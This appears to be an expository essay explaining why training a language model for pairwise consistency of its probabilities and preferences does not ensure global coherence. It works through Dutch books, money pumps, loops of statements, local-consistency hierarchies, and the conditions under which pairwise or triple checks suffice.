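# Why pairwise consistency training does not guarantee global coherence

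## What coherence requires and what consistency training covers

Consistency training trains a language model on whether its answers to related questions fit together, rather than on whether each answer is right. A model that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow should give the same figure when a user rewords the question, and 30 per cent when asked for the chance of no rain. This training needs no answer key, because a 70 per cent chance of rain and a 50 per cent chance of no rain are inconsistent whatever the weather turns out to be.

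Much consistency training compares a model's answers two or three at a time, but people usually want coherence across all of them. An agent is coherent (or globally coherent, where the contrast matters) when all of its answers together fit one probability distribution, one preference ordering, or both. Local consistency is a weaker condition, which requires only that every small group of answers, taken alone, could belong to a coherent agent. When the groups are pairs, the condition is called pairwise consistency. An incoherent agent can still be locally consistent. Training a model until every pair of its answers agrees therefore does not guarantee coherence, although under some conditions the local checks are enough.

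### Probabilities and Dutch books

The usual standard for probabilities goes back to Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 treated a stated probability as a price. If an agent assigns probability 0.6 to an event, 60 cents is a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. A world is one complete way for the statements under discussion to be true or false. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the agent's stated probabilities that loses the agent money in every world.

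An agent assigns probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. The agent therefore considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bettor sells the agent both tickets, the agent spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather, a certain loss of 20 cents. If both probabilities were 0.4, the bettor would instead buy both tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1.

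De Finetti's theorem applies to any finite collection of statements with known logical relations. The stated probabilities permit no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution over the worlds yields all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that prices that break the axioms of probability always permit a Dutch book, while prices that obey them never do (Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the second half in 1955). The economist Isaiah Andrews bases a proposal for testing and training language models on this equivalence. His *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a model whose answers permit no Dutch book has passed every coherence test that could be run on those answers. Passing a test of a few selected relations does not guarantee that the model would pass the rest.

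The sure loss is only a way to diagnose incoherence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an incoherent agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bettor, and it could even win for certain if somebody placed the same bets in the opposite direction. Coherence is also no sign of accuracy. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that incoherence is common in current models' stock forecasts, but it also gives the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

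### Guaranteed profit

A Dutch book either exists or doesn't, but training calls for a measure of how incoherent an agent is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an agent who assigns 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation, and so pays $1.02 for a certain dollar. This agent is much less incoherent than the one who assigns 0.6 to both. Guaranteed profit, the most a bettor can be sure of winning per unit of total stake, captures the difference. A ticket's stake is the dollar it may pay, so two tickets make a total stake of 2. The sure win of $0.20 in the rain example is therefore a guaranteed profit of 0.10, compared with 0.01 in the encyclopedia's example.

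Andrews and Sarkar compute this quantity as the value of a linear program, a type of maximization problem with fast standard methods of solution. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of statement $i$, let $w_i$ be 1 if the statement is true in world $w$ and 0 if it is false, and let $b_i$ be the bettor's stake, negative when the bettor sells. Then

$$\text{guaranteed profit} = \max_{|b_1|+\dots+|b_n|\le 1}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(w_i-p_i).$$

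The value is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee in every possible world by choosing the stakes. The total stake is capped because a bettor facing incoherent prices could otherwise increase this profit without limit by scaling up the bets. The value is never negative, because the bettor can stake nothing, and it is zero when the stated probabilities are coherent.

The same number is also the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where distance means the largest change to any one probability. In the rain example, moving both figures from 0.6 to 0.5 changes each by 0.10, and reaching any other pair that sums to one would change at least one figure by more than that.

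The profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of stake equals the distance $d$ between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set. That coherent set differs from the stated probabilities by at most $d$ anywhere, so if we average the bettor's profit over the distribution behind it, each unit of stake gains at most $d$. A certain profit cannot exceed the average, so the bettor can guarantee no more than $d$. To show that the bettor can guarantee at least $d$, we treat the stated probabilities as a point in space and the coherent sets as a solid body with flat faces. A box that reaches a distance $d$ from the point along every axis touches this body without cutting into it, so a flat surface fits between the two. The tilt of that surface gives the proportions in which to bet on the statements, and bets in those proportions win at least $d$ per unit of stake in every world. Dragonevskiy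 (2026) proves this in a few lines in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and credits the result to earlier work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger.

Adding a statement to the set available for betting can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. Dragonevskiy also considers a bettor who may combine at most $k$ logically related statements in one set of bets. That bettor's guaranteed profit equals the worst incoherence within any single permitted group. It never falls as $k$ increases, and it reaches the full value once $k$ covers all the statements. A pairwise check therefore gives a lower bound on the full value. A profit from any pair proves that the agent is incoherent, but the agent may still be incoherent if no pair yields a profit.

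### Preferences and money pumps

The corresponding fault in preferences is a preference cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting option. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a job candidate who holds contract A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A corrupt dean lets the candidate swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 20 dollars each time. The candidate ends with the original contract and 60 dollars less. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each accepted by the agent, that leaves it with its original option and less money.

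A candidate who knows all three offers in advance can avoid the standard money pump. She knows that at the third offer she would pay to get from B back to A, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C. Gustafsson accepts this objection and arranges the offers differently. The candidate starts with A and may first pay a small fee to keep it and end the matter. If she declines, she may swap A for B, and if she declines that as well, A for C. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C at the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is then a choice between B and A minus the fee. She prefers A to B by more than the fee, so her foresight leads her to pay for what she already had. The same construction works for a cycle of any length, with one more offer for each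 further option.

No single preference in the cycle is wrong by itself. On the usual definition, strictly preferring A to B rules out preferring B to A, so two options can never form a cycle. A model may still answer differently when a user lists the same two options in the other order, and pairwise training can catch that. A cycle through three or more options appears only when someone looks at the comparisons together.

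Transitivity requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C, which rules out preference cycles. An agent without cycles may still not maximize expected utility, which means assigning a number to each outcome and choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The standard axioms for expected utility maximization are completeness (the agent can rank any two options, if only as equally good), transitivity, and two conditions on gambles called independence and continuity.

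### The training objective

Ordinary training scores a model's answer to one input at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for training language models on self-consistency, propose to score answers jointly. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two related inputs and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the model's answers. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y_1\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\;y_2\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_2)}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big].$$

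The model, with parameters $\theta$, answers the two inputs separately. The function $\phi$ scores how consistent the two answers are, and the expectation averages that score over the randomness in the answers. In the simplest version, $\phi$ is −1 when the inputs have a chosen relation but the answers lack the matching one, and 0 otherwise.

Three relations are enough for most purposes. Two paraphrases of a question should get the same probability. A statement and its negation should get probabilities that sum to one. If one statement entails another, as snow in Oslo entails snow in Norway, the second should get a probability at least as high as the first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses these three relations to search for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models state.

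Pres and colleagues illustrate factual consistency with a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Their rule requires opposite answers whenever two statements contradict each other. This is right for a statement and its negation, but too strong for two statements that cannot both be true but can both be false, as both are in this example.

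The objective extends to $n$ inputs by letting $\phi$ score all $n$ answers at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y_1\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\,\dots,\,y_n\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big].$$

In this form, the objective could reward coherence itself over the statements in a group if the answers are stated probabilities and $\phi$ is the negative of the guaranteed profit. The gap between consistency training and coherence therefore comes from the size of the groups and the choice of relations, and a trainer can change both. Andrews recommends something close to this objective, with penalties that reach zero only when a probability distribution or a utility function fits all the answers collected.

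Pairs are easier to train on. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement between a model's stated rule for handling a class of requests and its response to one such request. When the researchers trained the stated rules this way, a separate model that used them to predict refusals improved from 36 to 92 per cent accuracy. But each term of the objective compares one rule with one response, never two rules with each other.

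A model can also get a high consistency score without being useful. Pres and colleagues warn of trivial solutions and "degenerate fixed points", such as a model that becomes so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. The simplest case with probabilities is a model that answers 0.5 to every question. It passes all three checks, even though its answers don't indicate which statements are true. It gives paraphrases the same probability, its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one, and it never gives an entailed statement a lower probability than the statement that entails it. Pres and colleagues propose keeping an ordinary training objective that rewards correct or helpful answers alongside the consistency score, or keeping the model close to its earlier version during consistency training.

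### Pairs, cycles and worlds

Training on every pair covers only a small part of the ways the answers could be incoherent. Ten options make 45 pairs but 1,112,028 possible directed cycles of three or more options, any one of which would rule out a consistent ranking. Similarly, $n$ logically independent statements make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n$ worlds, so 20 statements make 190 pairs and 1,048,576 worlds.

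A check can be easy even when it covers a large number of constraints. Finding a cycle among ten options, for example, does not require going through a million candidates. One can remove an option to which the agent prefers no other, then repeat with those that remain. If every option can be removed this way, the order of removal is a ranking that fits every preference. If at some point each remaining option has another remaining option preferred to it, following those preferences upwards must eventually lead back to an option already visited, which completes a cycle. The work grows roughly with the number of pairs. Andrews describes a similar case from economics, in which a finite system of linear inequalities can check a condition on consumers' choices that rules out cycles of any length.

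Checking coherence is computationally hard in general when an agent gives probabilities for statements that combine others, such as "A or B" or "A and not C". The existence of $2^n$ possible worlds is not enough to make it hard. If the agent gives probabilities only for $n$ logically independent statements, any values between 0 and 1 are coherent, because the statements can be treated as separate coin tosses with those probabilities.

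### Coherence and expected-utility maximizers

The gap bears on an old argument about whether training will turn capable AI systems into coherent expected-utility maximizers. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out a version in which anyone can lead an agent whose preferences do not fit expected-utility maximization to give up things it values for no gain. A companion article, AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists three ways such faults might disappear: the agent reforms its own preferences, the people or selection processes that produce agents favour coherent ones, or coherent agents win in competition. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, quotes writers who conclude that an agent which avoids each kind of self-destructive behaviour will act as if it had a utility function. He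 replies that money-pump arguments are not theorems and rest on substantive assumptions, at least one of which is probably false. Some of these arguments also assume that removing exploitable inconsistencies one at a time ends in coherence. That would be true only if each repair left the earlier ones intact and every remaining fault eventually showed up in a group of answers small enough for someone to check.

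## Three events whose probabilities agree in pairs but not together

An agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of three statements, A, B and C, and probability 0 to each of the conjunctions "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". Each statement might say, for example, that a different firm will win part of a contract. The six probabilities are incoherent, although the probabilities of any two statements and their conjunction are coherent.

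For A and B, the reasoning goes as follows. A has probability 1/2 and never occurs together with B, so "A without B" has probability 1/2. "B without A" likewise has probability 1/2, which leaves nothing for the case where neither occurs. Only one distribution fits the pair:

| | B true | B false |
|---|---|---|
| **A true** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **A false** | 1/2 | 0 |

The same table fits A and C, and B and C. The tables agree where they overlap, since each gives every statement in it probability 1/2.

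A joint distribution for all three statements would have to match all three tables. In every world with positive probability, exactly one of A and B would be true, exactly one of A and C, and exactly one of B and C. No such world exists, because with only two possible truth values, at least two of the three statements must be both true or both false.

*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells a parable that the mathematician Ernst Specker built on the same numbers in 1960. A seer asks each of his daughter's suitors to predict which of three boxes contain a gem. The suitor then opens two boxes that he marked as both full or both empty, and always finds one full and one empty. Random guesses should succeed a quarter of the time, but no suitor ever succeeds. The trick works only because nobody can open all three boxes, since two of them would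 have to match. The agent above gives each pair probability 1 of differing. Liang and colleagues calculate that a coherent agent's average over the three pairs cannot exceed 2/3, because at most two pairs can differ in any one world.

### A Dutch book with six bets

A bettor can exploit this agent by selling it tickets on A, B and C for 50 cents each and taking its tickets on the three conjunctions for free, since the agent prices them at zero. The bettor receives $1.50 from the sales, then pays $1 for each event that occurs and collects $1 for each pair of events that occur together.

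| Events that occur | Received at the start | Paid out on A, B and C | Collected on the conjunctions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.50 | $0 | $0 | $1.50 |
| 1 | $1.50 | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| 3 | $1.50 | $3 | $3 | $1.50 |

The bettor gains at least 50 cents in every world on a total stake of $6, which is 1/12 per unit of stake. No other set of bets guarantees a higher rate, because the highest guaranteed rate equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, measured by the largest change in any one probability. That distance is at most 1/12, since lowering the probabilities of A, B and C to 5/12 and raising those of the conjunctions to 1/12 makes the set coherent. The new probabilities come from a distribution that gives 1/4 to each of the three worlds with exactly one event and 1/12 to each of the three worlds with exactly two.

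The bettor needs all six tickets. If the agent gives no probability for A, the other five fit a distribution in which B alone and C alone each occur with probability 1/2. If it gives none for "A and B", the other five fit a distribution in which A and B occur together without C half the time, and C occurs alone the other half. The other four cases work the same way, with the letters exchanged. Any check of five or fewer answers will therefore find them coherent.

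Any five of the answers also determine the sixth. Given the other five, the only coherent probability is 0 for A and 1/2 for "A and B". Whichever answer the agent gives last differs by one half from the value the other five require, so it is impossible to tell from the six numbers alone which one is wrong.

### Loops of any length

The same inconsistency can arise with any larger number of statements. Suppose an agent is certain that $S_1$ has the same truth value as $S_2$, that $S_2$ has the same truth value as $S_3$, and so on up to $S_n$, but also that $S_1$ and $S_n$ have opposite truth values. The three-event example has this form with $n=3$ if we replace B with "not B". A then has the same truth value as "not B", which has the same truth value as C, yet A and C have opposite truth values. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, trace such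 constructions to G. S. Tseitin, who in 1968 built large sets of logical clauses that cannot all be true together, although any fixed number of them can be.

The agent gives probability 1 to each of the $n-1$ claims that two neighbours have the same truth value, and probability 0 to the claim that $S_1$ and $S_n$ do. A bettor sells it tickets on the first $n-1$ claims for $1 each and gets a ticket on the last claim from it for free. If $S_1$ and $S_n$ have the same truth value, the last ticket pays the bettor $1. If they differ, the truth value must change somewhere along the chain, so at least one of the tickets that the agent bought for $1 is worthless. Either way, the bettor wins at least $1 on a total stake of $n$, a guaranteed profit of at least $1/n$ of the stake.

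This is again the most that anyone can guarantee. Suppose exactly one of the agent's $n$ claims is wrong, and each is the wrong one with probability $1/n$. This distribution is coherent and differs from the agent's figure for each claim by $1/n$. If the agent leaves out any one claim, all the others are true in some world, so the bettor needs all $n$ bets.

Longer faults are therefore harder to find and pay less per unit of stake. A loop of 25 statements yields 0.04, and a loop of 100 yields 0.01. A loop of three has the same underlying fault as the six-bet book but yields 1/3, four times as much, because the agent in the loop prices the equivalences directly, whereas the earlier bettor had to assemble them from tickets on single events and conjunctions.

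### How tolerated errors add up

A model's answers rarely match exactly, so a practical check has to allow small differences. For example, a model might be given 26 wordings of one question, each a slight paraphrase of the one before, and its probability might fall by 0.02 at every step, from 0.75 to 0.25. A check that compares neighbouring wordings and allows differences of 0.02 would pass all 25 steps, even though the first and last answers differ by 0.5.

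With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ per step, $n$ steps allow a gap of up to $n\varepsilon$. A bettor who trades on two neighbouring wordings makes only 0.01 per unit of stake, but one who buys at 0.25 and sells at 0.75 makes 0.50. Unlike the fault in a loop, this one can be found by comparing a single pair of answers, if it is the right pair.

Errors accumulate in a similar way when one statement follows from several others. Ernest Adams's probability logic describes this with the uncertainty of a statement, $U = 1-P$, which is the probability that the statement is false. If a conclusion follows logically from premises $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$, then for any coherent agent

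$$U(\text{conclusion}) \le U(\gamma_1)+\dots+U(\gamma_n).$$

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the premises' probabilities of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this result to Patrick Suppes, who proved it in 1966. Adams and Levine conclude from it that someone who reasons from two, three or four fairly certain premises is unlikely to reach a highly improbable conclusion. Someone who reasons from many such premises can easily reach one. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each statement "this ticket will lose" has probability 0.999, but together they imply that no ticket will win, which has probability 0.

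A coherent agent can assign an uncertainty of 0.02 to each of twenty-five premises and still give the conclusion a probability of only one half. This happens when the argument needs every premise and no two premises are ever false together. When the argument doesn't need every premise, the sum of the uncertainties is too pessimistic a bound on the conclusion's uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of premises $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ with uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11, and the conclusion "$p$, and either $q$ or $r$". Adams's refined bound is 3/11, because it ignores $s$, which the conclusion doesn't depend on, and gives $q$ and $r$ half weight, since either one is enough.

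Adams's inequality concerns uncertainty that a coherent agent ought to have. A tolerance lets in further error on top of it, and Dragonevskiy combines the two in one formula. Suppose a derivation has $n$ steps, each of which uses the previous conclusion and at most $m$ further premises with uncertainty at most $\epsilon$. If the check allows the agent to miss Adams's bound by $\delta$ at each step, then

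$$U(\text{final conclusion}) \le U(\text{starting point}) + n(m\epsilon+\delta).$$

If the starting point is certain and each of 25 steps uses one extra premise, then with $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$ the final uncertainty can reach 0.5. Half of that is legitimate doubt about the premises, and the other half arises only because the check is lenient.

If an agent's uncertainty about a conclusion exceeds Adams's bound by $x$, a bettor can make a Dutch book against the agent by selling it a bet on each of the $n$ premises and buying from it a bet on the conclusion. The bettor's sure profit is at least $x/(n+1)$ per unit of stake. The loop of equivalences is the extreme case, in which the premises are certain and the agent gives their conclusion probability 0.

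Dragonevskiy adds that overconfidence in a derived conclusion also creates a Dutch book. The inequality doesn't support this, because it only sets a minimum for the conclusion's probability. A person can coherently think that rain is unlikely, that rain would certainly wet the street, and that the street will probably be wet anyway because a cleaning truck is due.

### The ladder from pairs to the whole

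Many checks lie between checking pairs and checking everything, and geometry gives a way to order them. Suppose an agent states a probability for each of $n$ statements and for the conjunction of every two. All the coherent lists of answers form a solid body called the marginal polytope. The lists that pass every pairwise check form a larger body that contains it, called the local polytope.

Four inequalities per pair describe the local polytope. The probability of "A and B" must not be negative, must not exceed that of A or that of B, and must not fall below $P(A)+P(B)-1$. For 20 statements this makes 760 inequalities. The number needed for the marginal polytope grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, according to *Convergence Rates of Smooth Message Passing with Rounding in Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* (2019). One inequality that the local polytope lacks is the one behind the six-bet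 Dutch book:

$$P(A)+P(B)+P(C)-P(A\wedge B)-P(A\wedge C)-P(B\wedge C)\le 1.$$

In the example the left side is 1.5.

For three statements, we can calculate how much larger the local polytope is. Suppose each statement has probability 1/2, and the agent can choose, for each pair, any probability between 0 and 1 that the two have the same truth value. Every choice passes the pairwise checks, so the permitted choices fill a cube. Requiring coherence removes four corners of the cube, each with a sixth of its volume, and leaves a third. Two thirds of the choices that pass every pairwise check are therefore incoherent.

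The three-event example lies at the tip of one of these corners, but answers far from certainty can be incoherent too. An agent might think that A and B match with probability 0.8, B and C with probability 0.8, and A and C with probability 0.2. If A and C differ, B must differ from one of them, so the probability that A and C differ cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, but the agent's answers imply that it is 0.8.

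Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams (not the logician) introduced a series of intermediate bodies in 1990, now known as the Sherali-Adams relaxations. As *Local consistency as a reduction between constraint satisfaction problems* (2023) explains, level $k$ calls for a probability distribution on every group of at most $k$ variables, with matching probabilities wherever groups overlap. If $L_k$ is the set of answers for which such distributions exist, then

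$$L_2\supseteq L_3\supseteq\dots\supseteq L_n.$$

$L_2$ is the local polytope and $L_n$ the marginal polytope. The three-event example passes the check at level 2 and fails at level 3. Checking takes much longer at higher levels. *Lower bounds for CSP refutation by SDP hierarchies* (2016) gives the time for a level-$k$ check as $n^{O(k)}$, or $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. Twenty statements form 1,140 triples but 184,756 groups of ten, each with 1,024 combinations of truth values.

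Checking every group smaller than the full set does not guarantee coherence in general. Atserias and Kolaitis show this with a construction that works for every $n \ge 3$. For $n=4$, there are four quantities that can each be 0, 1 or 2, and four possible groups of three. The agent is certain that the sum is divisible by 3 in three of the groups and leaves a remainder of 1 in the fourth. Within each group, it considers all combinations that meet the condition equally likely. Any two groups share two quantities, and both groups make all nine combinations of those two equally likely, so their distributions agree. However, each quantity appears in three groups, so the four sums must add up to a multiple of 3, while the agent's claims imply a total that leaves a remainder of 1. No joint distribution over all four quantities can therefore satisfy the agent's claims, even though every group of three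 is consistent with the others.

Dragonevskiy restates the ladder in terms of betting. At each level of his ladder theorem, the bettor described earlier may combine at most $k$ statements. For any fixed $k$, a computer can check the answers in polynomial time, while the full check is NP-complete. He infers that a limited agent can be coherent only up to some level. He also predicts that a model trained against bettors at one level will become coherent on new cases at that level but not at the next, and his training experiments test this prediction.

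The levels of the betting hierarchy do not match those of the Sherali-Adams hierarchy. Dragonevskiy's $k$ counts tickets, so a bettor limited to five cannot exploit the three-event example, even though it fails at Sherali-Adams level 3. His bettors may also combine only statements that fit a listed rule of inference, such as a statement with its negation at $k=2$, or two statements with their conjunction at $k=3$. A bettor with a short list of rules could miss the six-bet book even with enough tickets, because no single rule of that kind covers all six statements.

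The two ladders differ much more on loops. A bettor needs 25 tickets to exploit a loop of 25 equivalences, but the loop already fails at Sherali-Adams level 3, because that level also requires distributions over groups the agent was never asked about. Since $S_1$ certainly matches $S_2$ and $S_2$ certainly matches $S_3$, $S_1$ must match $S_3$ in the distribution over those three. In the same way, $S_1$ must match $S_4$ in the distribution over $S_1$, $S_3$ and $S_4$. Repeating this step shows that $S_1$ must match $S_{25}$, which contradicts the agent's answer for that pair.

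### When pairs are enough

Pairwise checks do guarantee coherence when the tested pairs contain no loop. Draw a dot for each statement and a line for each tested pair. If the lines connect all the dots without forming a loop, the drawing is a tree. Let $p_s(x_s)$ be the probability that statement $s$ has truth value $x_s$, and let $p_{st}(x_s,x_t)$ be the agent's distribution for a tested pair. Provided the pair distributions agree on every statement they share, this formula always gives a joint distribution that fits them all:

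$$P(x)=\prod_{s}p_s(x_s)\prod_{(s,t)}\frac{p_{st}(x_s,x_t)}{p_s(x_s)\,p_t(x_t)}.$$

The second product runs over the tested pairs, and 0/0 counts as 0. The formula describes a procedure that starts at any statement and draws its truth value at random with the stated probability. The procedure then follows each line to a neighbour and draws that neighbour's truth value from its conditional probability given the one just drawn. A tree has only one route to each statement, so no later draw can conflict with an earlier one. When the formula is summed over the two truth values of a statement at the end of a branch, the factors for that statement add up to 1, which leaves the same formula for a smaller tree. Repeating this until one pair remains gives exactly that pair's distribution, which confirms that the formula reproduces the stated pairs.

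Without the question about "A and C", the three-event example is a tree, with lines from A to B and from B to C. The formula gives probability 1/2 to the world where A and C occur without B, and 1/2 to the world where only B occurs. This joint distribution matches all five remaining answers. It also gives "A and C" probability 1/2, so the agent's answers become incoherent only when it is asked about that conjunction and answers 0.

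The guarantee covers only the answers the agent has given. A tree on 20 statements uses 19 of the 190 pairs, and the guarantee does not constrain the agent's answers about the other 171.

The result also assumes exact agreement on shared statements. If a check tolerates small differences, the shape of the tree affects how much they can add up. The 26 paraphrases formed a chain, so the first and last could differ by 0.5. Comparing one paraphrase with each of the other 25 takes the same number of comparisons at the same tolerance, but then no two can differ by more than 0.04.

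In 1962, Nikolai Vorob'ev extended the tree result to groups of any size by identifying exactly which collections of groups let matching distributions always extend to a joint one. Atserias and Kolaitis prove that these are the acyclic collections, which a simple procedure can identify. The procedure repeatedly deletes any statement that appears in only one group and any group that lies inside another, and the collection is acyclic if nothing is left. It deletes all of the pairs AB, BC and CD, but none of AB, BC and AC, because each statement appears in two groups and no group lies inside another. Adding the triple ABC makes this second collection acyclic, since all three pairs lie inside the triple. Catriel Beeri and colleagues found the same condition for database tables in 1983, apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's work.

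The theorem's converse also holds, so for every collection that is not acyclic, some set of answers matches on all the overlaps but is still incoherent. Other answers on the same collection may be coherent, so a loop among the tested pairs removes the guarantee of coherence but does not prove that the answers are incoherent.

A tester can restore the guarantee by asking more questions. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) states the positive half of the theorem for drawings of dots and lines. A joint distribution exists if every loop of four or more dots has a shortcut across it and the agent gives matching distributions for every group whose members are all connected to each other. For a loop of $n$ statements, drawing lines from $S_1$ to all the others is enough, which divides the loop into $n-2$ triangles. Exact checks on those triangles would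 then catch any fault in the loop, whatever the loop's length.

Tolerating small guaranteed profits weakens this remedy as well. An agent that is certain that each statement matches the next, but also that the first and last differ, must raise its probability that $S_1$ differs from $S_i$ from 0 to 1 as $i$ goes from 2 to $n$. If it spreads the rise evenly over the $n-2$ triangles, each triangle yields a guaranteed profit of only $1/(3(n-2))$, which for 25 statements is 1/69, or about 0.014. A check with a tolerance of 0.02 would pass every triangle, although the full set of 25 bets on the original loop still yields 0.04.

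## A ranking of a hundred options with one comparison reversed

An agent ranks 100 options from 1, the best, to 100, the worst. It follows this ranking whenever it compares two options, except that it prefers option 100 to option 1. Its 4,950 answers contain a preference cycle through all 100 options, because it prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on down to 100, which it prefers to 1.

Very few triples of options are cyclic, meaning that their three preferences form a cycle. The cyclic triples here are those that contain 1, 100 and any one of the other 98 options, so there are 98 out of 161,700, or 0.06 per cent. An agent that answered by coin toss would make about a quarter of all triples cyclic, since two of the eight possible sets of answers to a triple form a cycle.

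Three trades are enough to exploit the agent. Holding option 1, it pays a small fee to swap it for 100, a second fee to swap 100 for 50, and a third to swap 50 for 1. It ends up with option 1 again, having paid three fees. A trader could also move the agent through every option from 100 back to 1, but would earn the same fee per trade. Only the swap of 1 for 100 depends on the reversed comparison, and an agent with a consistent ranking would also accept the other two trades.

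### Random triples and chosen trades

A tester who draws 1,000 triples at random will miss this fault about 55 per cent of the time. Finding it with 95 per cent probability takes about 4,940 triples, or 14,800 questions, many of them repeats. Asking about each of the 4,950 pairs once takes a third as many questions and is certain to find it.

This is also the easiest single reversal to find. If the agent had instead reversed its preference between 1 and 3, only the triple of 1, 2 and 3 would be cyclic, and a random sample of 1,000 triples would not include it more than 99 per cent of the time.

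A sample with no cycles is therefore weak evidence of coherence. A tester who finds none in 1,000 random triples can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all triples are cyclic, because at that rate such a sample would still contain no cycles about 5 per cent of the time. That allows about 485 cyclic triples, five times as many as this agent has.

To be certain that all the answers fit one ranking, a tester must check nearly all of the 4,950 comparisons. Suppose the answers so far fit one ranking. An unchecked pair could still be the reversed one if another option ranks between its two members. The tester can skip only pairs of neighbours, because reversing such a pair just swaps their places in the ranking. No option can belong to two skipped pairs, so the tester can skip at most 50 comparisons.

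A trader who chooses the offers is much more likely to hit the reversed comparison than a tester who samples at random, even if the trader doesn't know the agent's preferences. Suppose the trader repeatedly offers options 1 to 100 in order, charging a small fee for each swap, and the agent judges each offer by itself. A consistent agent would trade up to its favourite during the first round and never trade again. The agent with the reversed comparison swaps 1 for 100 at the end of a round, 100 for 2 early in the next, and 2 for 1 at the start of the one after that. It pays three fees every two rounds for as long as the trader continues, even though almost all triples of options are consistent.

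### Why checking every triple is enough

Checking every triple of options does guarantee coherence here. The agent has a strict preference between every two options, so if its preferences contain a cycle, some three of the options in that cycle also form a cycle.

To prove this, take a cycle of four or more options in which the agent prefers $A_1$ to $A_2$, $A_2$ to $A_3$, and so on to $A_k$, which it prefers to $A_1$. The agent must also have a preference between $A_1$ and $A_3$. If it prefers $A_3$, then $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ form a cycle of three. If it prefers $A_1$, removing $A_2$ leaves a cycle with one fewer option. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three. In the hundred-option example, this process removes options 2, 3 and so on until only 1, 99 and 100 remain.

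If no triple is cyclic, the preferences therefore form a ranking. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) calls it well known that, for finitely many options, complete strict preferences are transitive exactly when they form a ranking without ties. Numbering the options from the bottom up then gives a utility function. The proof uses shortcuts to divide a loop into triangles, as with a loop of statements, but here the agent has already answered the questions that supply the shortcuts.

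The guarantee fails if comparisons are missing. Suppose a tester asks only about options that are next to each other in the ranking, and about options 1 and 100. The 100 answers form a cycle through all the options, but no three options have all been compared with each other. Any 99 of these answers are consistent with a ranking.

Checking triples for cycles also fails if the agent declines to compare some options. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but has no preference between A and C or between B and D. None of the four triples contains a cycle, but the four options together form one. Checking triples for transitivity instead would flag all four, but it would also flag an agent whose only preferences are A over B and B over C, which contain no cycle. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley traces the claim that agents are exploitable unless they maximize expected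 utility to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, and finds that the paper confuses transitivity with the absence of cycles.

Finally, it fails if the tester tolerates a small rate of errors. With $n$ options, reversing the comparison between first and last makes a share $6/(n(n-1))$ of the triples cyclic. With 25 options this is 23 of 2,300, or 1 per cent, so a test that allows 1 per cent would pass an agent with a cycle through every option. The share shrinks as the number of options grows, so with more options even a stricter test could pass such an agent.

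Allowing no cyclic triples is hardly practical if the agent sometimes slips. If an otherwise consistent agent independently gets each comparison wrong with probability $e$, the expected share of cyclic triples is $e(1-e)$. For 100 options and a slip rate of 1 per cent, random slips would produce about 1,600 cyclic triples, making it hard to detect the 98 that come from one firm but reversed preference.

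### Agents that avoid the pump

An agent that declines to compare two options may be indifferent between them or have what philosophers call a preferential gap. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. In Thornley's example of a gap, someone chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not make them prefer it. Completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options, rules out gaps.

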